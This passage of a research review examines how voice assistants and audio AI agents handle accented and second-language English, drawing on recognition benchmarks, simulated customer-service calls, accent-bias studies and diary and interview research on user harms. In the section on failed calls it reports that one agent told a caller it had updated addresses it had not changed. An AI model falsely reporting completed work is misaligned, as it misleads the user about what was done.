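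Some of the table's figures are discouraging for voice agents that process sound directly. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model that accepts audio, was no better than Google's dedicated recogniser, Chirp 3, on five of the six accents, and was much worse on Japanese. A general model may still work out what someone meant from a sentence it would transcribe badly, but the test did not measure this.

Tu and colleagues conclude that large gaps remain between standard and accented English, but their accent test can't show how large because it has no recordings of mainstream American or British speakers. Conversation on YouTube is hard to transcribe whoever is talking. The benchmark also includes English speech from older adults, on which Whisper's WER was 16.7%, close to its 17.3% for Chinese accents. GPT-4o Transcribe's WER was 36.9% on the same older-adult recordings, so its high error rate is not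 confined to accented speech. Older adults are an imperfect comparison because age also makes speech harder to transcribe, but much of the error in the table probably comes from the recordings rather than the accents. Short commands spoken to a nearby device should be easier to transcribe.

Twelve of the 15 systems performed worst on Scottish English, a native accent. Irish English came last in the British and Irish set that Metzger and colleagues used. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) examines another native variety that current systems recognise poorly. These results suggest that the default at the recognition stage is a few standard accents, chiefly American ones, rather than native speech in general. A native speaker from Glasgow may be further from that default than a fluent L2 speaker from Manila.

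Specialist vocabulary adds errors for any speaker. Tu and colleagues separately scored names and technical terms in English videos on twelve subjects. The error rate on these words for the best system in each subject ranged from 5% in the humanities to 23% in artificial intelligence. The study did not combine this test with the one on accents, so the results don't show whether L2 speakers' technical terms are misrecognised more often than their other words.

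Many accents still have no test of their own. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) addresses one such gap with recordings of 57 speakers. L2-ARCTIC has no Nepali speakers, and an Indian collection with a Nepali category recruited those speakers in India. Current open-source recognisers did substantially worse on the new recordings than their developers had reported for LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobooks. But the new recordings also differ from LibriSpeech in their texts and recording conditions, so to isolate the effect of accent, researchers would need native speakers to read the same prompts on the same equipment.

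## What accent changes after the words are transcribed

A recognition error can spoil the task that follows, but an accent could also affect the answer when the system has recognised every word. Suppose two people use identical words to ask how to rescue burnt rice, and the one with a foreign accent gets a shorter, vaguer reply. Better speech recognition would not help that person. Command assistants were unlikely to fail this way because their recognisers passed on only text. Audio-native models process the sound itself, so the voice can influence the reply.

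### Accents in simulated customer-service calls

To measure how accents affect task completion, Ray and colleagues ran the 114 retail tasks on clean calls, on calls with noise, accents or interruptions added one at a time, and on calls with everything together (the "realistic" condition). The table gives the share of tasks that each company's voice agent completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
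|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Caller interrupts, coughs or talks to others | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents reduced task completion the most on average, but the effect varied widely among the three agents. With accented callers, xAI's agent completed 21 fewer tasks than in the clean condition, OpenAI's 13 fewer and Google's one fewer.

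Some of these losses are due to chance. The researchers ran the clean retail test twice under the same conditions, and their pooled figures imply that OpenAI's agent completed 81 tasks in one run and 73 in the other. Its loss of 13 tasks is not much larger than that difference of eight. xAI's loss of 21 is harder to attribute to chance, since its two clean runs differed by only about four tasks.

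However, xAI's agent did better with all the complications together than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other complications partly compensate for accents, but random variation seems at least as likely, since it is hard to see why adding street noise would help. The drop from clean to realistic calls is statistically significant for all three agents, but the paper leaves the accents-only comparison to its supplementary materials.

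The callers were also simulated. GPT-4.1 wrote their lines, and ElevenLabs software turned them into speech, using voices based on short written descriptions. The clean calls used two American voices. The accented calls used five others: a Bengali man from Dhaka, a woman from Sichuan, a Senegalese man whose first language is French, a woman from Maharashtra, and a white woman in her early eighties whose description mentions no foreign accent.

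The descriptions differed in more than accent. The man from Dhaka was supposed to speak slowly and sound far away, while the woman from Sichuan was supposed to speak fast. An agent that had trouble with distant or elderly voices would therefore appear to have trouble with accents.

The test also leaves out much of what makes second-language speech difficult for an assistant. GPT-4.1 was instructed to add fillers and restarts, but not to use a second-language speaker's phrasing, so no caller had to find another way to say "Fahrenheit". Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive.

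*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested audio models and found closely matching patterns of bias whether the questions came from standard synthetic voices or cloned ones. Changing the speed of the cloned speech affected the results noticeably more than changing its volume. That matters for L2 speakers, who tend to talk more slowly, though changing the speed of a recording doesn't reproduce their pauses.

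### How one wrong letter can spoil a task

A small drop in accuracy can cause many more tasks to fail, because the agent must identify the caller before it can do anything else. In a study by Ray and colleagues, two people reviewed 91 failed calls and found that identifying the caller was the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out.

One simulated customer, Mei Patel of Fort Worth, could identify herself by name and postcode, which together have eight letters and five digits. If errors are independent and the caller gets one try, an agent that recognises each character correctly 98% of the time gets all thirteen right in 77% of calls. At 95% per character, that falls to 51%. A three-point gap in recognition could therefore become a 26-point gap in completed tasks.

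Spelling a word aloud in a second language can also cause errors. The French name for the letter G sounds rather like the English "J", and the French name for J sounds rather like the English "G". A French speaker who slips into the French names can give the wrong letter even when the recording is clear.

Better recognition would not have prevented all the failures. The reviewers examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most agents completed in clean calls but not in realistic ones. They blamed transcription for 16 of the failures and the agent's faulty reasoning for another 16. In Patel's call, the agent looked up an email address she had never given. It eventually found her account, but made only one of the four changes she needed and told her it had updated addresses it hadn't changed.

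### Interruption rates

Ray and colleagues counted an interruption whenever the agent started speaking before the caller had finished, then divided the total by the number of caller turns. A turn can contain several interruptions, so the rate can exceed 100%. In Patel's call, the agent spoke over her three times during an opening turn of about 19 seconds. It later interrupted her after she had spelled the first letter of her surname.

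| Agent | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 1% | 14% |
| xAI | 44% | 84% |

(The paper's text gives Google the lowest rate, but its tables show OpenAI's agent interrupting least.)

The paper reports these rates only for clean calls and for calls with all the complications combined, so they don't show how often an accent alone leads to interruptions. The increase could come from noise or coughing. xAI's agent also interrupted often when callers had American accents and the line was clear.

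In the realistic calls, callers sometimes said things like "hold on a second" to someone else, which the agent was supposed to ignore. Google's agent did so 45% of the time, xAI's 21% and OpenAI's 10%. The Mandarin speakers in Dublin who muttered to themselves or rehearsed a word would probably have set off many unwanted replies from these agents.

Agents might interrupt real L2 speakers more often than they interrupted the simulated callers, which were instructed to answer in one or two words where possible. Such short answers give an agent few chances to break in. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings of real people, labelled for five kinds of disfluency. Each scenario required the agent to carry out several linked actions. Of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime did best, completing 60% of the scenarios and interrupting in 13.5%. The disfluency labels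 help answer questions about fluency, but a separate comparison by accent would still be needed.

### Newer voice agents

All three companies have since released better agents. In an update on their test, Ray and colleagues report that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026. They attribute the latest jump to reasoning, where the model works through a problem before it acts.

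Scores have risen further since then. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Phonic 1 completed 79.9% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 up to 74.5% and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 71.6%. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model from the March paper, scored 38.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live reached 68.6% with extended thinking and 30.1% in its ordinary version. Reasoning therefore probably accounts for much of the progress, and the scores may be a poor measure of how well the agents recognise accented speech.

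The scores are not strictly comparable with the March results. A later Chinese edition, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, calls the test τ-Voice 2.0 and says GPT-Live-1 ran with extra instructions and a different setting for the simulated caller.

Neither edition breaks the scores down by accent, so a high average could still hide an agent that fails most calls from one voice.

### When a misheard number becomes a wrong answer

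*Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the British bank NatWest, examines how transcription errors affect the actions that follow. The researchers recorded 90 people reading questions about their spending. A speech recogniser transcribed each question, and a language model turned the transcript into a tool call, an instruction that banking software can carry out. Each call had five fields, such as the time period and any filter, and counted as correct only if all five were right.

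Most of the speakers had regional British accents, so the evidence is mainly about native varieties of English. A fourth group of about 26 people described their accents as non-British, but the paper doesn't give their first languages, and some may have been native English speakers from other countries. This group did not fare especially badly, and five of the eleven recogniser set-ups had their lowest word error rate on it.

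The recognisers sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six". The system then calculated a customer's spending over 16 or 6 days and presented the result as if it covered 60. In another case, "How much have I spent at Tesco" became "Hi Monte Santesco", and the system made no tool call. The second error probably does less harm because the customer knows to try again, even though the transcript looks far worse.

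Recognisers with lower word error rates generally produced more correct tool calls (*r* = −0.93), so word error rate is a reasonable guide when choosing between them. But it can be misleading. One recogniser had a word error rate of nearly 50% when a second person was talking loudly, yet 67% of the tool calls were correct. Most of its mistakes were extra filler words, and it preserved words such as "groceries" more often than some recognisers with lower error rates.

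21.9% of the tool calls were wrong, even though the recordings were clean and the word error rate averaged 6.0%. The most common problem was the time period. Some of these mistakes may have come from the language model, which can misinterpret "last quarter" even in a perfect transcript.

### The same question, a less helpful answer

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer et al., 2026) tested whether accent affects the reply when the question stays the same. The researchers cloned the voices of one man and one woman for each of six accents, then had all 12 voices ask the same 40 questions, once fluently and once with hesitations. Three audio-native models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) answered all 960 recordings.

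The researchers also had the models transcribe the speech. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent, and both did best on the Eastern European voices, so misrecognition is unlikely to explain any worse replies to those voices. The transcription check failed for LFM2-Audio, which sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. Its error rate was 57.4% for Eastern European voices, so it may not have understood them.

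Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged the written replies without information about the speakers, and 18 people judged a sample of them. Their judgments depended on how they compared the replies.

| Method | Result for Eastern European voices | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini rates each reply from 1 to 5 | slightly lower helpfulness | no (*p* = 0.33 for accent overall) |
| Gemini compares two replies | 142 wins, 192 losses, the rest ties | yes (*p* = 0.007) |
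| Gemini picks the best and worst of six | worst in 52 of 238 sets | no |
| People pick the most and least helpful of four | lowest rank | yes (*p* < 0.001) |

Gemini gave a large share of the replies a 3 on the 1-to-5 scale, so the ratings can miss smaller differences that direct comparisons can reveal. The result for Eastern European voices was the most extreme of six accents, which makes a chance finding more likely, but it would remain significant after a simple correction for testing six accents (6 × 0.007 = 0.042).

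For the human judgements, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model, which gives the replies to each accent a "worth" π. The probability that people prefer a reply to accent *a* over a reply to accent *b* is:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

Replies to Eastern European accents had a worth of 0.114, compared with 0.202 for replies to mainstream US English. People would therefore prefer the reply to the Eastern European voice in about 36% of comparisons between the two, rather than the 50% expected if the replies were equally good. Replies to Chinese voices would be preferred over replies to US voices about 38% of the time, a difference that was also significant (*p* = 0.004).

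The ranking doesn't separate native from non-native speakers, as a native-speaker default would. Replies to Indian voices ranked first, ahead of replies to US voices. Replies to Southern British English, which most people would consider a prestige accent, ranked level with replies to Latin American accents.

### What the accent comparison leaves open

The replies differed in substance but hardly in tone. When Gemini compared them for respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties. The least helpful replies were mostly generic and had a median length of 269 characters, against 517 for the good ones.

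The models also appeared unable to name the accents. They identified 35 of 180 correctly, barely above chance, and nearly always guessed mainstream US English. Developers can't rule out that accent affects a model's replies just because the model fails to identify accents.

But the study can't separate an accent from the person who has it, because each group is a single cloned voice. Replies to the Eastern European woman had an average helpfulness of 3.15, the lowest of any group, while replies to the southern British woman averaged 3.62. As Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge, the Eastern European woman's pitch or recording, or some flaw in the cloning, could have caused the difference. Asking more questions in the same voice wouldn't settle this. They would need several speakers for each accent to compare differences between accents with ordinary differences between people.

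The model also mattered a great deal. Gemini gave 879 replies a rating of 1 or 2, and only four of them came from Qwen3-Omni. Average helpfulness differed by 0.14 points between Qwen3-Omni's best- and worst-served accents, compared with 0.59 for LFM2-Audio, which may not have understood the questions. Accent probably has only a small effect on a capable model with good recognition, at least on questions like these.

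*VIBE* (2026) avoids the problem of synthetic speech by using recordings of real people, and finds that accent shifts audio models' open-ended answers. It repeats the test on the 24 speakers of L2-ARCTIC, the collection of second-language speech that McGuire used. The models most sensitive to accent on the first set of recordings were generally also the most sensitive on this one (ρ = 0.76). These shifts do not necessarily make the answers less useful.

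### Scoring a speaker

Some systems score the speaker instead of answering a question. Suppose an audio model gave the same script lower scores when it was read in certain accents, even though it transcribed every reading accurately. Neither wording nor misrecognition could easily explain the gap, so the sound of the voice would be the likely cause.

The emotion in a voice can affect a model's judgement even when the words are the same. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested audio models on recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. In direct comparisons, the models on average chose happy speech over neutral speech 53% of the time, while human listeners did so 41% of the time. Someone concentrating on their English may well sound less lively, and a model could mark them down for that even if it had no preference among accents.

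A system that scores only a transcript can also disadvantage people. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe job interviews and score the answers on clarity or keywords. If the speech recogniser turns a sensible answer into nonsense, the applicant loses points even if the software scores the text fairly.

### Which everyday requests are at risk

A model that gives an applicant a low interview score may still give the same person a good weather forecast. Scoring an interview requires the model to evaluate the speaker, including their voice, whereas the correct answer to a question about the weather doesn't depend on how the speaker sounds.

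When someone asks a voice assistant to set an alarm, play music or change the volume, the main risk is still a transcription error, because there is little room for a less helpful answer once the system has the right words. The same is true of exchanging a purchase, although the agent also has to reason correctly over a longer conversation.

A model has far more freedom when it gives advice than when it evaluates someone. It can answer a question about a difficult landlord with specific steps or a few platitudes. *VIBE* found on L2-ARCTIC that accent changed answers most when people asked for advice, with an average score of 8.25 on its measure of change, and least when the model reviewed job candidates, with 1.97. So accent can matter even when a model isn't grading anyone.

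Users would also have trouble noticing the difference. They would know something went wrong if an alarm rang 35 minutes late, but they can't compare vague advice with the advice another caller got, and the polite tone gives no hint of a problem.

None of this shows that Siri AI, Alexa+ or Gemini for Home gives worse advice to people with certain accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested other models, and the best of those showed the smallest differences.

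Developers could prevent the sound of a voice from influencing the advice by giving the language model only a transcript. Transcription errors and unusual phrasing would still reach the model, and it would lose cues that might help it, such as a hesitant tone. A good test would give the same model each recording and, separately, the exact words as text. Any difference between accents that disappeared when the model received text would have come from the audio. Ray and colleagues' software can run both agents that process audio directly and agents that work from a transcript, but they have not yet published a comparison of the two.

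## What diaries and interviews show about repeated failure

The Dublin participants used an assistant for a single session. Someone who owns one may run into the same failure every morning for a year and respond in ways that take weeks to develop, such as asking it to do less and less. There seems to be no published diary study of L2 speakers of English using a voice assistant. The diary evidence comes from other groups, mainly Black Americans who speak English natively and people who stammer. A handful of L2 speakers have described their experiences in interviews.

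### What a diary records

In a diary study, participants write or film short entries about a product over days or weeks, ideally right after using it. They can report failures that happened while they were cooking, driving or talking to someone else, which a study in a quiet laboratory would miss. They can also describe how they felt before the feeling fades. The entries may also show that someone stopped asking for music in the second week because the assistant kept playing the wrong song.

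Following people at home can also reveal problems whose causes they misunderstand. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, 12 of 39 older adults told researchers during check-in calls that they had difficulty asking the device questions. At a workshop on the problem, participants said that the device didn't seem to acknowledge them. Many were pausing too long after the wake word or working out a polite way to ask, and the device stopped listening before they made their request. L2 speakers who are still composing a sentence could easily pause for just as long.

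Diaries have serious weaknesses, though. People with complaints are more likely to volunteer, and the samples are usually small. Diaries also can't usually provide an error rate, because that requires the number of requests as well as the number of failures. Four reported failures could come from 10 requests (40%) or from 200 (2%). A day without an entry could mean that everything worked or that the person had stopped trying.

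Participants often can't tell what went wrong. If an assistant fails to set an alarm, it may have stopped listening too early or misrecognised the number, but the speaker sees the same result. Researchers therefore need recordings or logs to count cut-offs and misrecognitions. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) used recordings, logs and observation over nine months in the home of one adult with Down syndrome. The participant used Alexa for entertainment, information and daily routines, but it was less reliable with atypical speech, depended on particular wordings and lost context between turns. The same method would suit L2 speakers, though with more than one participant.

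The closest study to an L2 diary study of voice assistants is *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), in which 12 non-native English speakers kept diaries about using a dictation tool that helps them write with a language model. Participants needed good English, shown for instance by an IELTS score above 6.5, and were interested in creative writing. Dictating a story is also quite different from asking a smart speaker to set an alarm, because the writer can see and correct the text.

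### Two weeks with Black American users

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), followed 30 Black Americans for two weeks. All were native English speakers, so the study is only indirect evidence about non-native speakers. Google Research funded it, and three of the five authors worked there.

On the first day, participants described how well voice technology generally worked for them. Over the next five days, they each reported at least three occasions when they used it and recorded a one-minute video about how satisfied they were. They then described and re-enacted a bad experience, and finally carried out a set task such as phoning a relative. The diary itself took up only part of the two weeks.

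Seven people mentioned trouble with sending and dictating messages, the most common problem. Three people mentioned music, three mentioned names and three mentioned email. One participant's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another dictated a message that came out meaning the opposite of what they intended, which wasted a lot of someone else's time.

Of the 30 participants, 23 said errors frustrated them, about half said errors made them angry, and 10 reported anxiety. Twenty-eight had changed the way they spoke to get better results, and 20 were bothered by having to do so.

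The selection of participants made a figure as high as 28 out of 30 likely. Mengesha and colleagues chose them from 1,865 people who had answered a screening survey. To qualify, people had to have experienced errors and to believe that the errors were due to the way they spoke, which would give them a reason to try speaking differently. The researchers also asked on the first day whether participants had ever changed their speech, so the answers show how common the experience was in this group but not how often it happened during the study.

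Respondents were more divided on the role of race than the headline figures suggest. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group. Nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

Most participants blamed the technology for its errors. Nine said that its makers hadn't designed it for accents and slang, while only five blamed the way they had spoken. The Mandarin speakers in Dublin tended to blame themselves. This may be because L2 speakers already doubt their English, so a failed request seems to confirm the doubt, whereas native speakers know that other people understand them. But the two studies asked different questions of very different people, and nobody has compared the groups directly.

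### Three weeks with people who stammer

Bleakley, Rough and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Smart Speaker User Experience for People Who Stammer*, gave smart speakers to 11 people who stammer, recruited through a British charity and social media. Nearly all received a Google Nest Mini, which has no screen. The researchers asked for at least one diary entry a day for three weeks, and got an average of eight in the first 11 days and 6.8 in the remaining ten. Nine people also answered follow-up questions. The researchers collected no audio, so, unlike the Apple study of other people who stammer, they couldn't count cut-offs or misrecognised words.

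Participants described being cut off, particularly when saying the wake word. One person would get stuck on the first sound of "OK Google", and the smart speaker stopped listening before they could finish. For others, the device timed out during a block or ignored the command that came after one. A few preferred the Nest because they thought it waited longer than other devices.

The diaries show how much one person's success with a device could vary. Participants stammered more when they were tired, stressed or anxious, or when other people were in the room. One participant, who had a speaker in their own room and another in the family kitchen, stammered more in the kitchen even on the same command. Some avoided using a speaker in shared rooms. A researcher who tested participants alone on a good day would have overestimated how well the device worked for them.

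Failures also made later failures more likely. Participants said their first exchange of the day often affected the ones after it. Some began to expect trouble and blocked on words they could normally say, which caused the device to misunderstand them. L2 speakers might get caught in a similar loop if a failed request makes them plan the next one more anxiously and pause longer, which makes another cut-off more likely. The Dublin sessions were too short to test this.

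Participants often did not know why a request had failed. One had to make the same request three times and, as far as they could tell, spoke just as fluently each time. Another explained that a wrong answer can be more useful than no answer. If someone asks a smart speaker for the best place to buy chips and gets an answer about sheep, they know which word to correct. The Mandarin speakers in Dublin liked the phone's on-screen transcript for the same reason.

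The diaries also included positive experiences. People used the speaker to play music, check the weather and news, and switch on the kettle. Several found it less stressful than talking to a person because, as one put it, the device "wouldn't judge". Most thought it could help them practise difficult sounds. This gave them a reason to persevere that someone who only wants to know the time does not have, which may partly explain why Bleakley and colleagues report so much persistence.

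### Six kinds of harm

*Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) studied 16 multicultural users in Pittsburgh. In sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, each participant described a frustrating experience with an assistant and answered questions about it. They then drew the assistant as a person and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. One man drew Siri on a distant hill because it felt far away from him. Many drawings showed someone knowledgeable but incompetent, often with glasses and a lot of paper.

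At least 11 of the 16 participants listed English as their dominant language, so the sample is not simply a group of L2 speakers. The study's clearest evidence on L2 speakers comes from the four who listed Hindi, Marathi or Malayalam first. Language dominance is only a rough guide to L2 status, since people can be dominant in a language they learned second.

Wenzel and Kaufman sorted the consequences of poor recognition into six harms. The table gives an example of each and the speaker's dominant language.

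| Harm | Example | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|
| Relational harm | The assistant entered meetings wrongly in a man's calendar. He missed them and got the blame. | Hindi |
| Loss of service or benefit | The same man went back to keeping his appointments in a paper journal. | Hindi |
| Increased labour | A woman complained in her break-up letter of having to "bend over backwards" to be understood. | English |
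| Identity and cultural harm | A woman's phone responded to "OK Google" only when she put on a different accent. | Marathi |
| Physical endangerment | A driver got lost because the assistant didn't understand spoken requests for directions. | English |
| Emotional harm | A man was dictating text messages with bad news, and the transcription errors made him feel worse. | English |

These harms can happen together, as they did to the man with the calendar. Another participant, whose dominant language is Malayalam, said his grandmother used Siri to make phone calls because she found the iPhone's screen difficult. Relatives kept getting calls meant for someone else, some at night. They assumed the technology worked and told her, "You have to say it right!" When they visited, they discovered she had been saying the commands correctly. The family replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught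 her to use speed dial.

This is one of the study's most informative stories because it shows other people blaming the speaker, as the Dublin participants blamed themselves. When a product works for most of the family, the person it fails looks like the problem. However, the grandmother may not have been speaking English, since the same participant also talked about relatives with regional accents who struggled with a device set to Hindi.

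Three participants whose dominant language was English had trouble when they spoke Korean, their second language, to Korean assistants. One participant's relatives, who spoke Korean natively with a regional accent, also had trouble. Assistants in other languages may therefore work best for a standard variety, as English recognisers do.

Names and vocabulary caused trouble for fluent English speakers. One woman said her family had to mispronounce relatives' names on purpose to get the assistant to call them. A man who wanted to add Indian spices to his shopping cart tried their English names and then their Hindi ones. Neither worked, and he wondered whether he should learn other words or take accent training.

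The study can't show how common these harms are, because Wenzel and Kaufman accepted only people who had already had bad experiences and then asked them for a frustrating story. One researcher did all the coding. The evidence of physical danger comes from drivers who felt confused or unsafe, which is worrying, but nobody described an accident. The interviews are still much better evidence that these harms exist than a laboratory session could provide, because they can capture real consequences such as missed meetings.

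### The same errors, different reactions

People in an interview may be upset because a voice assistant fails them often or because each failure hurts more. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) separated these causes with an experiment in which they decided in advance which requests would fail.

The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who used voice technology at least several times a week. Each participant talked over Zoom to what they were told was a new voice assistant, but a researcher was choosing and playing the replies. Half of the participants, picked at random, got a version in which five of the 14 replies (35.7%) were wrong. For example, it played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. For the other half, one reply (7.1%) was wrong.

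Black participants who got more errors reported more self-consciousness, less positive emotion and lower self-esteem than those who got fewer. They also thought less well of the social groups they belonged to, and rated the assistant lower (4.46 on average, against 5.30). White participants were largely unaffected, though their self-esteem also fell, by less than that of Black participants. They rated the assistant slightly higher with more errors (5.06 against 4.77), but the difference was not statistically significant.

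Wenzel and colleagues explain the difference with research on microaggressions, which are small everyday slights that remind people of a prejudice against their group. People who have often been asked to repeat themselves, and who know of a stereotype about how their group speaks, may take "I didn't understand what you said" as another slight, while someone without that history can blame a bad microphone.

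The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it. The researchers could randomly assign errors, but not race or past experience. Black participants might have reacted more strongly because their own assistants had failed them more often, regardless of what they thought about prejudice. The researchers also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but their summary of the results doesn't mention finding it.

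The researchers based the high error rate on the average word error rate of 35% that Koenecke and colleagues had measured for Black Americans across five companies' recognisers. A word error rate can't be converted directly into a share of failed requests, so the high error rate is not a realistic estimate of what Black users experience, either.

Whether L2 speakers react in the same way is an open question, and Wenzel and colleagues list them among the groups to study next. L2 speakers may lose confidence in a similar way, because many have also had to repeat themselves to impatient listeners and know what some people assume about foreign accents. But they might instead regard an error as a routine part of using a language they are still learning. The experiment would be easy to run with native and L2 speakers, because the researchers control the errors and participants' pronunciation does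 not affect the replies.

The experiment measured feelings right after one short session. Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they had begun a field study with diaries and usage logs to find out what happens over a longer period.

### A survey of four American communities

The largest of these studies is a survey, *This Wasn't Made for Me*. Liang and Wassink (2026) analysed answers they collected from 215 people at four sites between July 2023 and August 2025. Some answered aloud in an interview and others filled in the questionnaire online.

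| Site | People | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | Black Americans |
| Gulf Coast (Mississippi and Louisiana) | 61 | Black Americans and French Creole speakers |
| Miami Beach | 43 | Hispanic and Black people, many with Caribbean roots |
| Tucson | 25 | Native Americans |

The survey mainly covers varieties of English spoken in the United States. It probably includes a fair number of L2 speakers, especially in Miami Beach and Tucson, but Liang and Wassink do not break down the results by first language.

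Of the participants, 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as a problem with voice technology, 51.2% said that assistants took their words out of context or did something unintended, and 27.4% felt self-conscious about their speech. All three figures were highest in Tucson, at 72%, 76% and 44%. The Tucson percentages are rough because they come from only 25 people, recruited through two Native American centres.

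Participants seemed willing to accept some errors. About 81% expected a recogniser to understand them at least 75% of the time, and only 28% expected it to do so always. An assistant that understood three requests in four could meet many of these people's expectations and would still be tiresome to use. One of the L2 speakers Wenzel and Kaufman interviewed similarly wanted assistants to pick up accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent".

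The clearest account of self-blame comes from a Tucson participant whose first language is Navajo. This person described automatically feeling inferior and sensing that "this is not something that was made for me". When the technology failed, their first thought was still "what am I doing wrong", even though they knew it wasn't their fault. Native speakers said similar things, including one in Atlanta who felt "inadequate speaking my own first language".

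In the Dublin study, Wu and colleagues suspected that people who blame themselves might give up on assistants sooner. Liang and Wassink's survey offers a little evidence against that. Self-blame was most common on the Gulf Coast, where participants were also the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. Only 36% of them reported stopping, compared with 80% in Tucson. The comparison involves just four groups that differ in many other ways, so we can't infer much about individuals from it. One possible explanation is that people who think the fault is theirs also think they can fix it by trying harder.

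### From repeating to giving up

Together, the studies suggest a common sequence. After a request fails, people repeat it, then exaggerate their pronunciation, then change their accent or wording. If that doesn't help enough, they limit themselves to commands that work, and some give up. The failures are well documented for L2 speakers, but the evidence for the later steps is uneven.

| Response | Evidence from L2 speakers | Evidence from other groups |
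|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Documented in Dublin | 82.8% in Liang and Wassink's survey |
| Exaggerate pronunciation | Documented in Dublin | 72.9% spoke louder, 66.7% enunciated more |
| Change accent | Documented in two interviews | Black Americans and others describe it |
| Change wording | Documented in Dublin | 59.7% in the survey |
| Keep to safe commands | Inferred | Documented for people who stammer |
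| Give up | A few individual cases | 49.8% in the survey reported stopping |

(The survey figures for loudness, enunciation and wording leave out Atlanta, where the questionnaire had a single broader option.)

No study has followed a group of people through all of these steps, and the survey covered which responses people used but not their order. The closest example of the whole sequence is a personal account in Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*. The writer, who is Puerto Rican, says her name to Siri three times with the Spanish pronunciation. Siri recognises it only when she gives in and says it the American way. She has since stopped using Siri.

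Repeating is a sensible first response because it takes little effort and sometimes works, even with identical words. People learn very little from it, though. One of the participants who stammered overcame the wake-word problem "mainly through repetition", but others never found out what was wrong with their failed attempts.

When repeating themselves doesn't work, people tend to speak as they would to someone who is hard of hearing or doesn't know the language well. Black older adults who had trouble waking a Google Home raised their voices and over-articulated the word "Google", according to *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*. A Gulf Coast participant in the survey compared it to "talking to a foreigner". Both groups in Dublin did much the same, so L2 speakers are not the only ones who do this.

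Slowing down can help or harm, depending on how it is done. One participant who stammered found that the assistant never cut in when they spoke at a steady, measured pace. But leaving gaps between the words ("set an alarm … for … fifteen") makes a cut-off more likely. An L2 speaker who thinks the assistant has misrecognised a word, when it has in fact stopped listening too early, may leave such gaps and make the problem worse.

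Changing accent goes further than speaking clearly, and the studies don't always separate the two. Mengesha and colleagues' figure of 28 out of 30 covers any change in speech. They cite Cohn and colleagues' finding that people lengthen their vowels after a recognition error, which is not a feature of any regional dialect. Some people in the survey clearly switched to another variety of English, such as the Gulf Coast participant who puts on a "white voice" for Siri. About a quarter of those surveyed imitated the assistant's way of speaking.

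The L2 evidence for this step comes mainly from two people in Wenzel and Kaufman's study. One is the woman who says "OK Google" in two accents. The other, the man whose grandmother used Siri, said that "how good your fake accent is also matters". His remark suggests that switching accents may be harder for L2 speakers. Many speakers of African American English also speak a more standard variety and can switch to it, though switching takes effort and can feel like a betrayal. Someone who learned English at twenty may have no second English accent to switch to, and a poor imitation could be harder to recognise than their ordinary speech.

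Some people refuse to change how they speak for a voice assistant. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher with a Trinidadian accent, told Scientific American, "I'm not switching, I'm not doing it." Studies that ask people what they do to make an assistant work will tend to miss those who have decided not to try.

In the Dublin experiment, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between L1 and L2 speakers in how much they changed their words after an error, even though rewording requires vocabulary and so ought also to be harder for L2 speakers. A participant who stammered asked "what events are there?" because "events" starts with an easy sound. An L2 speaker might choose a word because it is easy to pronounce or because it is the only one they can think of.

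Most of the people in Bleakley and colleagues' study kept to the same commands throughout the three weeks. One said of a favourite, "That's the command I know I won't stammer". L2 speakers very likely do the same at home, but evidence is missing, largely because the Dublin tasks gave participants no chance to settle on a few requests that worked reliably.

The evidence of L2 speakers giving up consists of individual cases, such as the man who returned to a paper journal. Liang and Wassink describe the survey's figure of 49.8% as complete discontinuation, but everyone in the survey reported using voice technology regularly, and "Stop using technology" was one item on a list of things that people do when a system fails. Many who ticked it may have typed the message instead, or dropped one product and kept another. However, Liang and Wassink also cite a finding by Pospisil and colleagues that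 about 76% of people who consider the effort and the worries excessive will never return to voice assistants.

Cutting back on using an assistant and quitting altogether can both hide the problem from the companies that make assistants. A non-native speaker who now uses only one dependable alarm command will have few failures in the logs, and one who has quit will have none. If a company judges its assistant by the share of requests that succeed, that share could rise because the people the assistant fails most often have stopped using it.

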